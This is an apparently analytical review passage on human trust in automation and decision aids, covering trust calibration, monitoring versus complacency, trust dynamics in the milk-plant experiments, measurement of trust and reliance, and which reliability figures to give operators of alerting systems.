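In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot with software that compared the user's trust with the chatbot's trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Trustworthiness started at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each user's starting trust was calculated from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, with an average of 0.658. The software allowed a gap of 0.06 to 0.08 between the two values, depending on the task. It therefore classified the user's trust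 as too low at the start of all 15 sessions, before the user and chatbot had exchanged a message, although the users had reported a fairly positive disposition to trust the chatbot.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up produced this conclusion. A test of general knowledge measures something different from performance on the legal, financial and hiring tasks the users were about to do. But a better test would not have solved the whole problem, because nobody had established that a given number meant the same thing on both scales.

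The scales also caused a problem with the allowed gap, which Ding and colleagues made smallest for legal tasks so that the software would be most sensitive where they thought the risk was highest. But it would have flagged a smaller share of steps in legal sessions (64%) than in hiring (69%) or finance (82%), because the gaps in legal sessions tended to be smaller. Ding and colleagues conclude that software should compare the evidence behind the two estimates instead of subtracting one from the other.

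This is a strong objection to calculating a "trust gap", but a weaker one to the idea of appropriate trust. The reliance rule compares two probabilities, and trust only has to lead the operator to the right decision. Researchers can also check whether a person's trust rises and falls with the automation's capability, which requires no common unit. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) takes a similar approach, linking people's repeated trust judgements to the system's performance on particular cases. Many earlier studies used a single overall rating, which can't show whether trust rose and fell at the right times.

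A researcher could also ask operators how many of the next 100 cases they expect the automation to get right. The answer would be in the same unit as the automation's capability, but it would measure a belief about performance rather than the attitude of trust.

### Checking less can be the right choice

Investigators often take infrequent monitoring as a sign of overtrust. In 2003 Neville Moray objected that infrequent monitoring can be the best strategy, because every look at a reliable controller takes time from the operator's other tasks. Moray and Inagaki had complained in 2000, in a passage quoted by Aerossurance, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals.

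The worked example supports Moray's point. Suppose the operator can find out whether conditions are difficult only by checking. If conditions are difficult in 20% of cases, the check is worthwhile when it costs less than 5. If they are difficult in only 1% of cases, it must cost less than 0.25. An operator who skips a check that costs more than this will occasionally miss a failure, but skipping it is still a good decision.

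A missed failure does not prove that the operator trusted the automation too much. An investigator would have to show that the operator checked less often than the costs and risks justified. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model intended for this comparison, which gives the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, but data from earlier experiments showed that participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored in a more costly way. This suggests that they were not just responding sensibly to good automation, although the result depends on the costs the model assigns.

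Moray's argument is weaker as a defence of the officers on the Royal Majesty. Raising the loss from an error from 100 to 1,000 increases the value of a check for conditions that occur in 1% of cases from 0.25 to 2.95. The officers were taking a passenger ship towards shoals, and a comparison with Loran-C would have taken little effort. Infrequent checks might have been reasonable in the open ocean, but they became less so as the ship neared land.

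### Trust as exploration

Robert Hoffman and colleagues describe trusting as continual exploration, in which people learn what the automation can do as the work and the technology change. They object to the idea that trust is a level a designer can set correctly.

The reliance rule ignores what an operator could learn by trying the automation. For example, an operator may believe that an automatic controller is right 80% of the time when it is right 95% of the time. With a threshold of 0.85, she works by hand and never discovers her mistake. By her own estimate, each trial would add 5 units of expected loss compared with manual work, so 20 trials would add 100. But if the trials revealed the true figure, using the controller would reduce her expected loss by 10 units per case, making up the 100 within ten cases. It can therefore be worth relying on automation before trusting it enough to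 meet the threshold, as long as an error during the trial would not be catastrophic.

This is a good reason to let operators test automation safely, perhaps in a simulator or while the stakes are low. Calibration is still necessary, because exploration is useful for bringing people's expectations closer to what the automation can do, and an operator who has to act now must use what they have learned so far. Lee and See's temporal specificity also allows for trust that keeps changing, although it does not explain how people get the evidence for those changes.

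### Automation that responds to people's goals

John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review, later questioned whether calibrating trust should be the main goal. In 2021 he and Erin Chiou argued that research on calibration had paid too little attention to how people can influence automation and to results for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience. They wanted automation to respond to people's goals as well as inform people about itself.

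A ship's officer may want to pass well clear of a fishing boat while the autopilot is holding the planned line. A good display would calibrate the officer's trust by showing that the autopilot will stay on the line, so the officer would know to take over. That would help the officer cope with the conflict between the plan and the boat, but a more responsive autopilot would resolve it by letting the officer ask for a wider berth and then steering accordingly.

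The example also shows that the reliance rule is ambiguous, because the probability that automation is "right" depends on whose goals define right. An autopilot that keeps to its planned line 95% of the time may meet the officer's goals less often, and the officer could not tell this from the manufacturer's reliability figure.

Even so, responsiveness adds to calibration more than it replaces it. The officer still has to judge whether the autopilot can carry out the new request. If the autopilot accepted requests it could not fulfil, its apparent cooperation might encourage overtrust. The argument probably matters more for systems that take a larger part in deciding what to do. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee write that increasingly capable and interactive AI challenges the older picture in which a person supervises a machine doing a well-defined task.

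### Decisions without a known right answer

In October 2026, Benk and Sokol made a more sweeping criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that researchers have applied trust calibration well beyond the problems it suits. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. It is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the recommendation was well placed, but the decision may still have been poor, because waiting for the fog to clear or turning back might have been wiser than taking either path.

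Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust makes sense only in what decision theory calls small-world problems, where people know the possible situations and consequences, and the probabilities are at least knowable. In large-world problems, some of this is impossible to know. They limit calibration to small worlds because it has three requirements. Someone must be able to tell whether the automation's output was correct. The standard for judging the output must stay the same, but advice from an AI system may change what its user wants. The goals and options must be settled in advance, but working these out is the hardest part of many real decisions.

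Benk and Sokol also see relying on AI as only one way to handle uncertainty. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit listed several others in 1999, including following a rule, keeping to a routine and taking small steps. Someone who asks only whether to trust the recommendation may never consider these alternatives. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help people choose a strategy and work out what they are trying to achieve, as well as recommend an answer.

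Guo and colleagues define calibration more precisely, but Benk and Sokol argue that this framework works only because it assumes that the payoffs are known and the decision problem is settled. They are right, and the simpler reliance rule has the same limitation. However, their own proposal is a conceptual argument without experimental support, and they admit that people find it hard to call a decision successful when it ends in injury. They also accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and do not claim that trust is irrelevant.

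Much of supervisory control is fairly well defined. For example, someone can check whether a ship's position on a map is accurate enough for safe navigation. But the Royal Majesty ran aground partly because of a situation that the autopilot's designers had not foreseen, so neither they nor the officers could have quantified how well the system would perform in it. Routinely comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have revealed the error without anyone having to foresee its cause.

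## How does trust change with experience, and how far does it govern reliance?

Trust can match the automation's capability only if people revise it as they see the automation succeed and fail. Much of the early evidence on how they do this comes from a simulated milk plant that Neville Moray used with Muir and John Lee in the 1980s and 1990s.

### The milk plant

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteurization plant from Muir and Moray's description and repeated their experiment. Raw milk ran from an input vat through a pump and a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85°C counted as pasteurized and went to the output vat. Hotter milk had burned and went to waste, and cooler milk went back to be heated again. The operator tried to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the input vat run empty, which would crash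 the plant. The operator always adjusted the heater by hand but could either type in pump rates or let an automatic controller run the pump.

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment used two pumps and a heater, each with a manual and an automatic setting. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

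Muir and Moray varied the kind of fault. In Jieun Lee's replication, the pump delivered exactly the flow requested, always 10% too much, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. The pump rate display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways, which made nine combinations.

These experiments gave operators a real choice between manual and automatic control and let them see the results, though with little at stake.

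### What a fault does to trust

Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the automation works as well as before, from chronic ones, which persist. After an acute failure, trust falls and then recovers over several trials. During a chronic failure, trust falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it, and can then rise again while the fault remains.

In Lee and Moray's plant, trust did not fully recover when the pump's reliability improved. Slow recovery may be reasonable, because a pump that has failed once may fail again, and an operator can't tell from one good trial that the repair has worked.

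Trust also depends heavily on the automation's worst behavior. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray reported that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. An operator who judged the pump only by the milk it produced would have ignored such a sign, but operators had some reason to heed it, because a fault that is harmless today may matter under other conditions.

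Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, probably because people can correct for a constant error. An operator who wants 20 litres a second from a pump that always delivers 10% too much can set it to about 18, but can't make a similar correction for a pump that errs at random. Riley found in 1994 that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

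Jieun Lee's replication supports this only in part. Three of her twelve participants let the vat run empty, which left nine for the analysis. Their average trust was 83.0 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 74.9 when it varied at random. Pump errors had no clear overall effect on trust. The constant pump error hurt production more than the random one, with average scores of 90.8 and 95.1, but did not lower trust correspondingly. In interviews, participants often could not say what kind of error they had met, so the experiment was a weak test of how they respond to different kinds.

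A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent controllers. Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a component to another function of the same component, but not to other components. This fairly high functional specificity is sensible if the components are independent. The GPS receiver and autopilot on the Royal Majesty were not independent, so an officer with reason to doubt one should have doubted both.

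Early experience has a lasting effect on trust. In a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis, people trusted and used automation less afterwards if its reliability started low and then improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and declined. Estimates of the reliability level below which trust collapses range from 60% to 90%. Lee and See conclude that there is no single threshold, because trust also depends on when failures happen, their consequences and the operator's expectations.

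### Why trust lags behind capability

Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. Lee and See describe this as a first-order process, in which a change in the automation has its largest effect on trust at once and a shrinking effect afterwards. In a simplified version, trust closes a fixed share *k* of its gap to capability on each trial:

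new trust = old trust + *k* × (capability − old trust)

Suppose *k* is 0.3, and trust and capability both start at 0.9. A fault cuts capability to 0.5 for three trials, and then someone repairs it. (As in the reliance examples, trust here is an estimate of the probability that the automation will be right.)

| Trial | Capability | Trust | Trust minus capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
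| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.14 |
| 4 (repaired) | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 |

The same lag produces overtrust during the fault and distrust after the repair. An operator with a higher *k* has higher temporal specificity, so their trust would follow both changes more closely. A higher *k* isn't always better, because operators see individual results rather than the automation's capability. Someone with a *k* near 1 would lose nearly all their trust after one unlucky failure and regain it after one lucky success.

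The simplified model also assumes that trust rises as readily as it falls, which the experiments contradict. Suppose that on each trial trust closes 30% of the gap between it and capability when falling, but 10% when rising. After the repair, trust would then take 16 trials instead of five to come within 0.05 of capability. Lee and See suggest the term hysteresis for a delay that depends on the direction of change.

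### Seventy-five people and an imperfect adviser

Lee and Moray's participants encountered only a few faults. Yang and colleagues wanted to know how people adjust their trust when failures are common, so they gave 75 people a memory test with an unreliable decision aid. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Then, in each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they remembered, saw the aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct, then rated their trust in the aid on a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

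| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. If a success adds 1.2 points and a failure removes 3.7, trust holds steady when the aid is right about 76% of the time. Below that, trust gradually falls, even though an aid that is right 70% of the time may still be more accurate than the person using it.

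The size of these adjustments did not depend significantly on the aid's overall reliability, but participants with a less reliable aid saw more failures. Average final trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80% and 82 for the one at 90%.

Yang and colleagues also looked for outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result. When participants were right at first and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched to the wrong one. The aid was wrong in both cases, but participants lost less trust when its mistake didn't lead them to a wrong answer.

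In supervisory control, this could mean that an operator who keeps catching the automation's errors in time loses less trust than those errors justify, and is unprepared for an error they don't catch. However, participants chose whether to switch, and they may have switched when they trusted the aid more and so had more trust to lose. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome.

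Correct advice also raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong (+1.9) than when it had been right (+1.2). Yang and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, a bias in which one judgement influences another. The larger increase could also be reasonable, because a picture the participant failed to recognise was probably harder, which made a correct recommendation better evidence of the aid's ability.

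### Distrust that cuts off its own evidence

In the memory test, participants saw every recommendation whether or not they followed it. Operators who stop using an automatic controller no longer see how it performs, so their distrust can persist.

Suppose two operators use a controller only when they think it is right more than 85% of the time, the threshold in the earlier example of the reliance rule. The controller is actually right 95% of the time. One operator starts with trust of 0.86, so she uses it. With *k* at 0.3, her trust rises to 0.89, 0.91 and 0.92 over the next three trials. The other starts at 0.84 and works by hand, so his trust stays at 0.84. Because their starting trust differed by 0.02, one operator always uses the controller and the other never does.

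Lee and See think this loop may explain why people tend towards fully automatic or fully manual control, and why they differ so much. Among the nine operators in Jieun Lee's analysis, three ran the pump only by hand and three only automatically. This fits the loop, but habit alone would produce much the same pattern.

High trust can also sustain itself. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray found the same. An operator who trusts a controller and seldom checks it may therefore miss occasional faults, so their trust keeps growing when it should fall.

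A period of manual work may help people detect automation failures. In a flight simulation that Lee and See cite, participants had several tasks while automation monitored the engines. Participants who took over engine monitoring for 10 minutes were afterwards substantially better at detecting failures of the automation than those who had left it automated throughout.

Trust does recover fully in some settings. Jieun Lee cites a 2019 study by Kraus and colleagues of cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. Drivers' trust fell just after such a request, then began rising again as the car drove without errors. Unlike operators who switch to manual control for good, these drivers kept seeing the automation work after the setback.

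### What else shapes trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined studies of many influences on trust. Across 30 studies that compared conditions or groups, the average difference in trust was 0.48 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Across 16 studies that reported correlations, the average correlation was 0.34.

In the correlational studies, characteristics of the automation were more closely related to trust (0.41) than characteristics of the person were (0.16). In the comparisons, the two had similar effects (0.53 and 0.49). There were too few studies of environmental factors to estimate their effect. These results are good evidence that designers can influence trust through the automation itself, but they don't show whether a change in trust will change what people do.

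### Self-confidence

Operators choose between using the automation and doing the task themselves, so their reliance depends on their self-confidence as well as their trust. In John Lee's second plant experiment, people tended to use an automatic controller when they trusted it more than their own skill, and to work by hand when the reverse was true.

This resembles the reliance rule, with trust replacing the automation's accuracy and self-confidence replacing the operator's accuracy. Self-confidence can be misplaced too, as Liu, Fuld and Wickens showed in 1993. They built automation from each participant's own behaviour, so that it performed exactly as well as the participant, but people still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

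Errors by the automation may also matter more to people who think they can manage without it. In a study of a car navigation aid, mistakes reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In 1996, Riley found that students had more self-confidence than pilots, trusted automation less and gave it fewer tasks. He attributed the difference to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation.

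Operators may also abandon failing automation more readily than failing manual control. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) disturbed either automatic or manual control in the milk plant. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances impaired their manual control, even if persisting led to a catastrophic failure. The two situations weren't quite equivalent, since operators with no working automation had to switch. Still, the finding shows that people can stay with manual control long after it has stopped working, and a display that raised their trust in the automation might not be enough to make them switch.

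In their 1994 analysis, Lee and Moray treated trust and self-confidence as independent. Yang and colleagues doubt this, because their participants' trust in the aid changed by different amounts depending on whether they had been right themselves. The objection has some force, but trust and self-confidence are still distinct. A single event, such as the aid being right when the person was wrong, can raise trust and lower self-confidence at once. Researchers who measure only one could easily attribute the other's effect to it.

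### How closely reliance follows trust

Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. John Lee's model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers. Those percentages reflect more than trust, because the model also included self-confidence and each operator's general bias towards manual or automatic control. It was also a time-series model, which uses earlier trials to predict the next, so some of its accuracy probably came from people carrying on as before.

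The replication found a much weaker relationship. Across 324 runs, the correlation between trust in the pump and time spent in automatic mode was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. That figure is uncertain because the runs all came from the same nine people.

Changes in the pump and its display had little effect on how much operators used automatic mode. They spent an average of 60% to 68% of their time in it in all nine conditions, although trust fell when the display varied at random. Most of the variation in use must have come from differences between operators, several of whom had settled on one mode.

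Participants in the replication also used automatic control 64% of the time, compared with 12% in Muir and Moray's original. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, or that her participants found manual control hard and lacked confidence in it. The two plants also ran at different flow rates, which may have affected how well people understood them. Reliance differed fivefold between two versions of one experiment, so no single correlation should be assumed to be typical.

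A 2024 review by Patton and Wickens concluded that the correlation between trust and dependence (their word for reliance and compliance) was quite low on average across individuals. They also found that as automation became more reliable, people's trust ratings rose about twice as fast as their dependence. In one experiment with a threat detector, people changed how much they relied on it without reporting any change in trust.

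The strong and weak results can both be right, because they partly concern different questions. Suppose an operator rates her trust between 4 and 6 out of 10 and uses the controller whenever it is above 5. A colleague rates his between 7 and 9 and uses the controller whenever it is above 8. Each operator's trust perfectly predicts when that operator will use the controller. But if each is above their own cutoff half the time, they use it equally often, even though he trusts it far more. A researcher who compared only their averages would conclude that trust and reliance were unrelated.

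For a designer, this means that a change in one operator's trust is probably more informative than a difference in trust between two operators. It also means a display that raises trust ratings may change reliance much less, or not at all, so a trial has to measure both trust and reliance.

### Asking people how much they trust

Yang and colleagues asked participants about trust in four ways in one experiment. Before the memory test, participants answered six questions about how readily they trust machines in general, such as whether they usually trust a machine until they have a reason not to. They rated their trust on a slider after every trial. At the end, they filled in Jian, Bisantz and Drury's twelve-item scale from 2000 and an eight-item version of Muir and Moray's scale.

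Respondents to the twelve-item scale rate, among other things, whether the system is deceptive, underhanded, dependable and reliable, and whether they are wary of it. Some of these items suit a dishonest person better than a picture-matching algorithm. Respondents also rate their familiarity with the system, although people can be very familiar with something they distrust. Muir and Moray's items are more directly about the machine's work. They cover how well it performs its function, how predictable its behaviour is and whether it will cope with new situations.

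The averages at the end of the experiment rose with the aid's reliability on all three measures, but not in the same way.

| Aid's reliability | Slider after the last trial | Twelve-item scale | Eight-item scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Trust ratings on the slider rose most between 70% and 80%, and ratings on the two questionnaires rose most between 80% and 90%. A researcher using only the slider might conclude that people barely distinguish a good aid from a very good one, while one using only a questionnaire might conclude that they barely distinguish a poor aid from a good one. Chance could explain some of this difference, since the three groups had only 75 people in total, but the resolution of people's trust seems to depend partly on how researchers ask about it.

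A person's general propensity to trust is a poor substitute for their trust in a particular system. Participants answered the propensity questions before they saw the aid, and their answers predicted their final trust to some extent, but so did the aid's reliability. This is another objection to Ding and colleagues' chatbot software, which calculated each user's starting trust from a similar questionnaire.

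Separate rating items may also fail to measure separate things. In Jieun Lee's replication, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage, and faith did not have the early importance it had in the original study. The journal article *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) also reports that faith was not the best predictor. But operators who rated the pump highly on one item tended to rate it highly on the others. When predictors overlap this much, small differences in the data can change which one appears strongest, and the replication had only nine operators. Neither the original result nor the replication's is strong evidence that trust develops in a particular order.

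### Watching what people do

Behavioural measures avoid these wording problems, but the choice of measure still matters. In the milk plant, researchers recorded how long operators left the pump in automatic mode, how often they adjusted it by hand and how often they looked at the controls. In the replication, trust correlated at 0.31 with time in automatic mode and at −0.48 with the number of manual adjustments.

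With decision aids, researchers usually record whether people follow the advice. Following it shows reliance only when the person would otherwise have done something else. Participants in the memory test almost never changed their answer when the aid agreed with it, so counting those cases as reliance would have made the aid look more influential than it was. Yang and colleagues avoided this by asking for an answer before and after each recommendation. But asking supervisors of automation to give their own answer first would change their job.

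Time in automatic mode is a good measure of reliance but a poor measure of trust, because workload and self-confidence affect it too.

Neither kind of measure is enough alone to establish calibration. In 2023, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed 96 publications on calibrating trust and concluded that weaknesses in measurement often limited what researchers could say about the effects of their designs. Repeated ratings, like those in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, show more than a single rating at the end, but asking people about trust after every trial may make them watch the automation more closely than they would at work.

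## Which reliability figures should operators be given?

Operators are slow to learn how reliable a machine is from its successes and failures, and they stop learning if they no longer use it. A designer could instead tell them at the start how reliable it is. But an alerting system has several reliability figures, which can differ widely.

### Three kinds of figure

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, sorted the figures that earlier experimenters had given people into three kinds: the overall success rate, the predictive values, and the hit and correct-rejection rates. All of them are calculated from the same four counts, which for the threat detector in their own experiment were 13 hits, 2 misses, 11 false alarms and 24 correct rejections over 50 trials.

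| Figure | Question it answers | Formula | This detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | How often is the detector right? | (hits + correct rejections) / all cases | 37/50 = 74% |
| Positive predictive value | When it alerts, how often is there a threat? | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 13/24 = 54% |
| Negative predictive value | When it is silent, how often is there no threat? | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 24/26 = 92% |
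| Hit rate | When there is a threat, how often does it alert? | hits / (hits + misses) | 13/15 = 87% |
| Correct-rejection rate | When there is no threat, how often is it silent? | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms) | 24/35 = 69% |

A salesman could truthfully quote any of these five percentages for the detector. The operator knows whether it has alerted and wants to know whether there is a threat. The predictive values show how likely a threat is, given an alert or its absence. The hit rate applies only to cases with a threat, and the operator doesn't yet know whether this is one.

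Du and colleagues therefore expected operators to do best with predictive values and worst with hit and correct-rejection rates. They expected the overall success rate to fall in between because it needs no further calculation but doesn't separate alerts from silences.

### Why most of the airport's alarms are false

Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with an airport security officer whose detector sounds an alarm for 95% of bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags that don't. Only 1% of bags contain a threat, so when the alarm sounds, the chance that the bag contains one is about 16%.

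Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(threat | alarm) = P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) / P(alarm)

Suppose 1% of bags are dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 95% of dangerous bags and 5% of harmless ones. The probability that a bag is dangerous and sets off the alarm is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095. The probability that any bag sets off the alarm is 0.0095 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.059. Dividing the first by the second gives a 16% chance that a bag that sets off the alarm is dangerous. The chance is this low because there are 99 harmless bags for every dangerous one, so false alarms outnumber correct ones by about five to one.

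When the detector stays silent, however, it is right about 99.95% of the time. The overall success rate of 95% hides both facts. That rate is also a poor guide to whether the detector is useful, because an unplugged detector would be silent for every bag and still be right 99% of the time.

People find this calculation difficult. They may not know the base rate, or may ignore it, and they easily confuse the probability of an alarm given a threat with the probability of a threat given an alarm.

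### The drone experiment

Du and colleagues tested their prediction on 61 students and excluded one for very poor performance. The students controlled a simulated swarm of drones in ten-second trials, using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair. If the detector recognised a person in any of four photographs from the drones, it played the word "Danger" and showed a red alert. The photographs were on a separate display, which took half a second to load and hid the tracking task. A student could therefore follow the detector without checking or stop tracking to look at the photographs.

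Students could earn up to 10 points per trial for tracking and up to 5 for detection, with fewer points the longer they took to report a threat. Each student did 50 trials with the detector described above and 50 with a better one, which produced 14 hits, 1 miss, 4 false alarms and 31 correct rejections. Each of the three groups of 20 received a different kind of figure. The students first practised calculating their figure from an example, and it then stayed on screen throughout. Nobody told them that threats occurred in 30% of trials.

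Compliance with alerts meant reporting a threat without looking at the photographs. Reliance on silence meant neither looking nor reporting.

| | Overall success rate | Predictive values | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less reliable detector: figures shown** | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Trust (0–100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Compliance with alerts | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Reliance on silence | 47% | 84% | 38% |
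| Total score per trial (out of 15) | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
| **More reliable detector: figures shown** | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
| Trust (0–100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
| Compliance with alerts | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Reliance on silence | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Total score per trial (out of 15) | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

The kind of figure shown had its clearest effect on how much students relied on a detector's silence, especially with the less reliable detector. That detector was right 92% of the time when it stayed silent, but a student who saw only "74%" had reason to trust its silence less. A student who mistook the 69% correct-rejection rate for the chance that silence was right would have trusted it even less. This probably explains much of the difference in reliance, although the experiment didn't test what the students thought their figures meant.

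Students given hit and correct-rejection rates also had significantly lower total scores than either of the other groups. They lost the points on tracking, because they kept leaving it to look at photographs. Their detection scores were about the same as everyone else's. Du and colleagues reported no significant difference in total score between the group given predictive values and the group given the overall success rate. The experiment therefore supports withholding hit and correct-rejection rates more strongly than it supports choosing predictive values over a single overall figure.

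The kind of figure had no significant effect on rated trust. Du and colleagues suggest that a single slider may have been too crude a measure of trust, or that students based their trust on the detector's actual performance, which they saw after each trial and which was the same in every group. This is another case where reliance changed a great deal without a detectable change in trust.

Compliance with alerts did not differ significantly either. Students in every group checked most alerts from the less reliable detector. Some said that the tracking was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs, which shows that points in an experiment don't fully capture what people want.

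### How often should an operator check?

Du and colleagues call predictive values the "gold standard of optimal behaviors". They reason that if silence is right 92% of the time, the operator needs to check only 8 of every 100 silent cases. By this benchmark, the students who relied on 84% of silences were close to the ideal of 92%.

The benchmark doesn't work, because the operator can't tell which eight cases to check. If all 100 look alike, any reason to check one applies equally to the others. An operator who checked eight at random would find, on average, fewer than one of the eight missed threats.

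In the airport example, Du and colleagues say that the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm, leaving aside the cost of missing a threat. An officer who picked 16 at random would probably find two or three of the 16 threats. Because any of the bags could contain a bomb, the officer should open all 100.

Following alerts only as often as they are right is what psychologists call probability matching, and it is usually a mistake. Suppose alerts are right 70% of the time and an operator can only follow or ignore them. An operator who follows every alert is right 70% of the time, but one who follows a random 70% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

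*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation from the same university, uses a cost threshold instead. Like the reliance rule, it compares a check's expected gain with its cost. In the drone task, looking at the photographs could gain at most 5 points, and only when the detector was wrong.

| | Chance the detector is wrong | Most a check can gain, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, less reliable detector | 46% | 2.3 points |
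| Alert, more reliable detector | 22% | 1.1 points |
| Silence, less reliable detector | 8% | 0.4 points |
| Silence, more reliable detector | 3% | 0.15 points |

In a later experiment with the same task and scoring, Schuler found that students scored 3.97 points lower on tracking in trials where they checked the photographs. With a loss that large, the students in Du's experiment should never have checked, so the best rates of compliance and reliance were both 100%.

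The 3.97 may be too high, since poor trackers may also have checked more often. But checking when the detector was silent would be worthwhile only if a check lost them less than 0.4 points, so the conclusion about silence is fairly safe. The conclusion about alerts is less certain. In any case, students given predictive values still did best when the detector was silent, because 84% is closer to 100% than 47% or 38% is.

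Matching appeals even to people who have worked out the alternative. In an example where checking is the better option, Schuler writes that operators should comply with alerts at a rate equal to the predictive value and check the rest. But Schuler's own inequalities imply that operators should check every alert.

Schuler also reanalysed the data from Du's experiment and counted the students who did the same thing at least 90% of the time. In the second half of the trials with the less reliable detector, 14 of the 20 students given predictive values relied on silence this consistently, compared with 2 of those given the overall success rate and 5 of those given hit and correct-rejection rates. Another 11 in the last group checked nearly every silence. The predictive-value group's average of 84% therefore came mostly from students who almost always relied on silence, along with a minority who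 checked more, and few students were matching how often they relied on it to a percentage.

When cases don't all look alike, it can be right to follow an aid in some cases and not others. Operators with some evidence of their own may need less of that evidence to report a threat after an alert than after silence. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates how large this difference should be from how well the aid distinguishes threats from harmless cases. If the aid is half as sensitive as the person, even ideal use improves performance very little, and relying on it too heavily can make the person perform worse than with no aid. If it is three times as sensitive, a person who gives it too little weight will perform worse than the aid would alone.

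*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures compliance and reliance by how far the person's cutoff for responding is from the best cutoff. The best cutoff is a sounder benchmark than the predictive value, but to use it the researcher must know how bad each kind of error is and how good the person's own evidence is.

The operator's own evidence may also be too weak to justify overriding an alert. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyzes a control-room operator who must decide whether to start cleaning a milk container when a sensor signals that it is empty. Given the example's costs and probabilities, the operator should comply with every alert, even one they suspect is false.

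### Do fixed figures help at all?

Du and colleagues did not test a group that received no figures, so their experiment can't show whether predictive values helped or the other figures did harm. Earlier studies had given mixed results, and Du and colleagues thought the experimenters' choice of figure might explain why.

In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave people a simulated combat identification aid. Its "friendly" answers were always right, but a soldier it called "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. Participants who learned how often the "unknown" warning was right, a predictive value, relied on the aid more appropriately than those who did not.

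Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, gave participants what amounted to a hit rate. They told people doing a flight task that the automation correcting abnormal gauge readings worked "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of the time. According to Du and colleagues, the study found that this information had no benefit for trust or performance. But the wording was vague and the comparison group came from a previous study, so the type of figure may not explain the lack of benefit.

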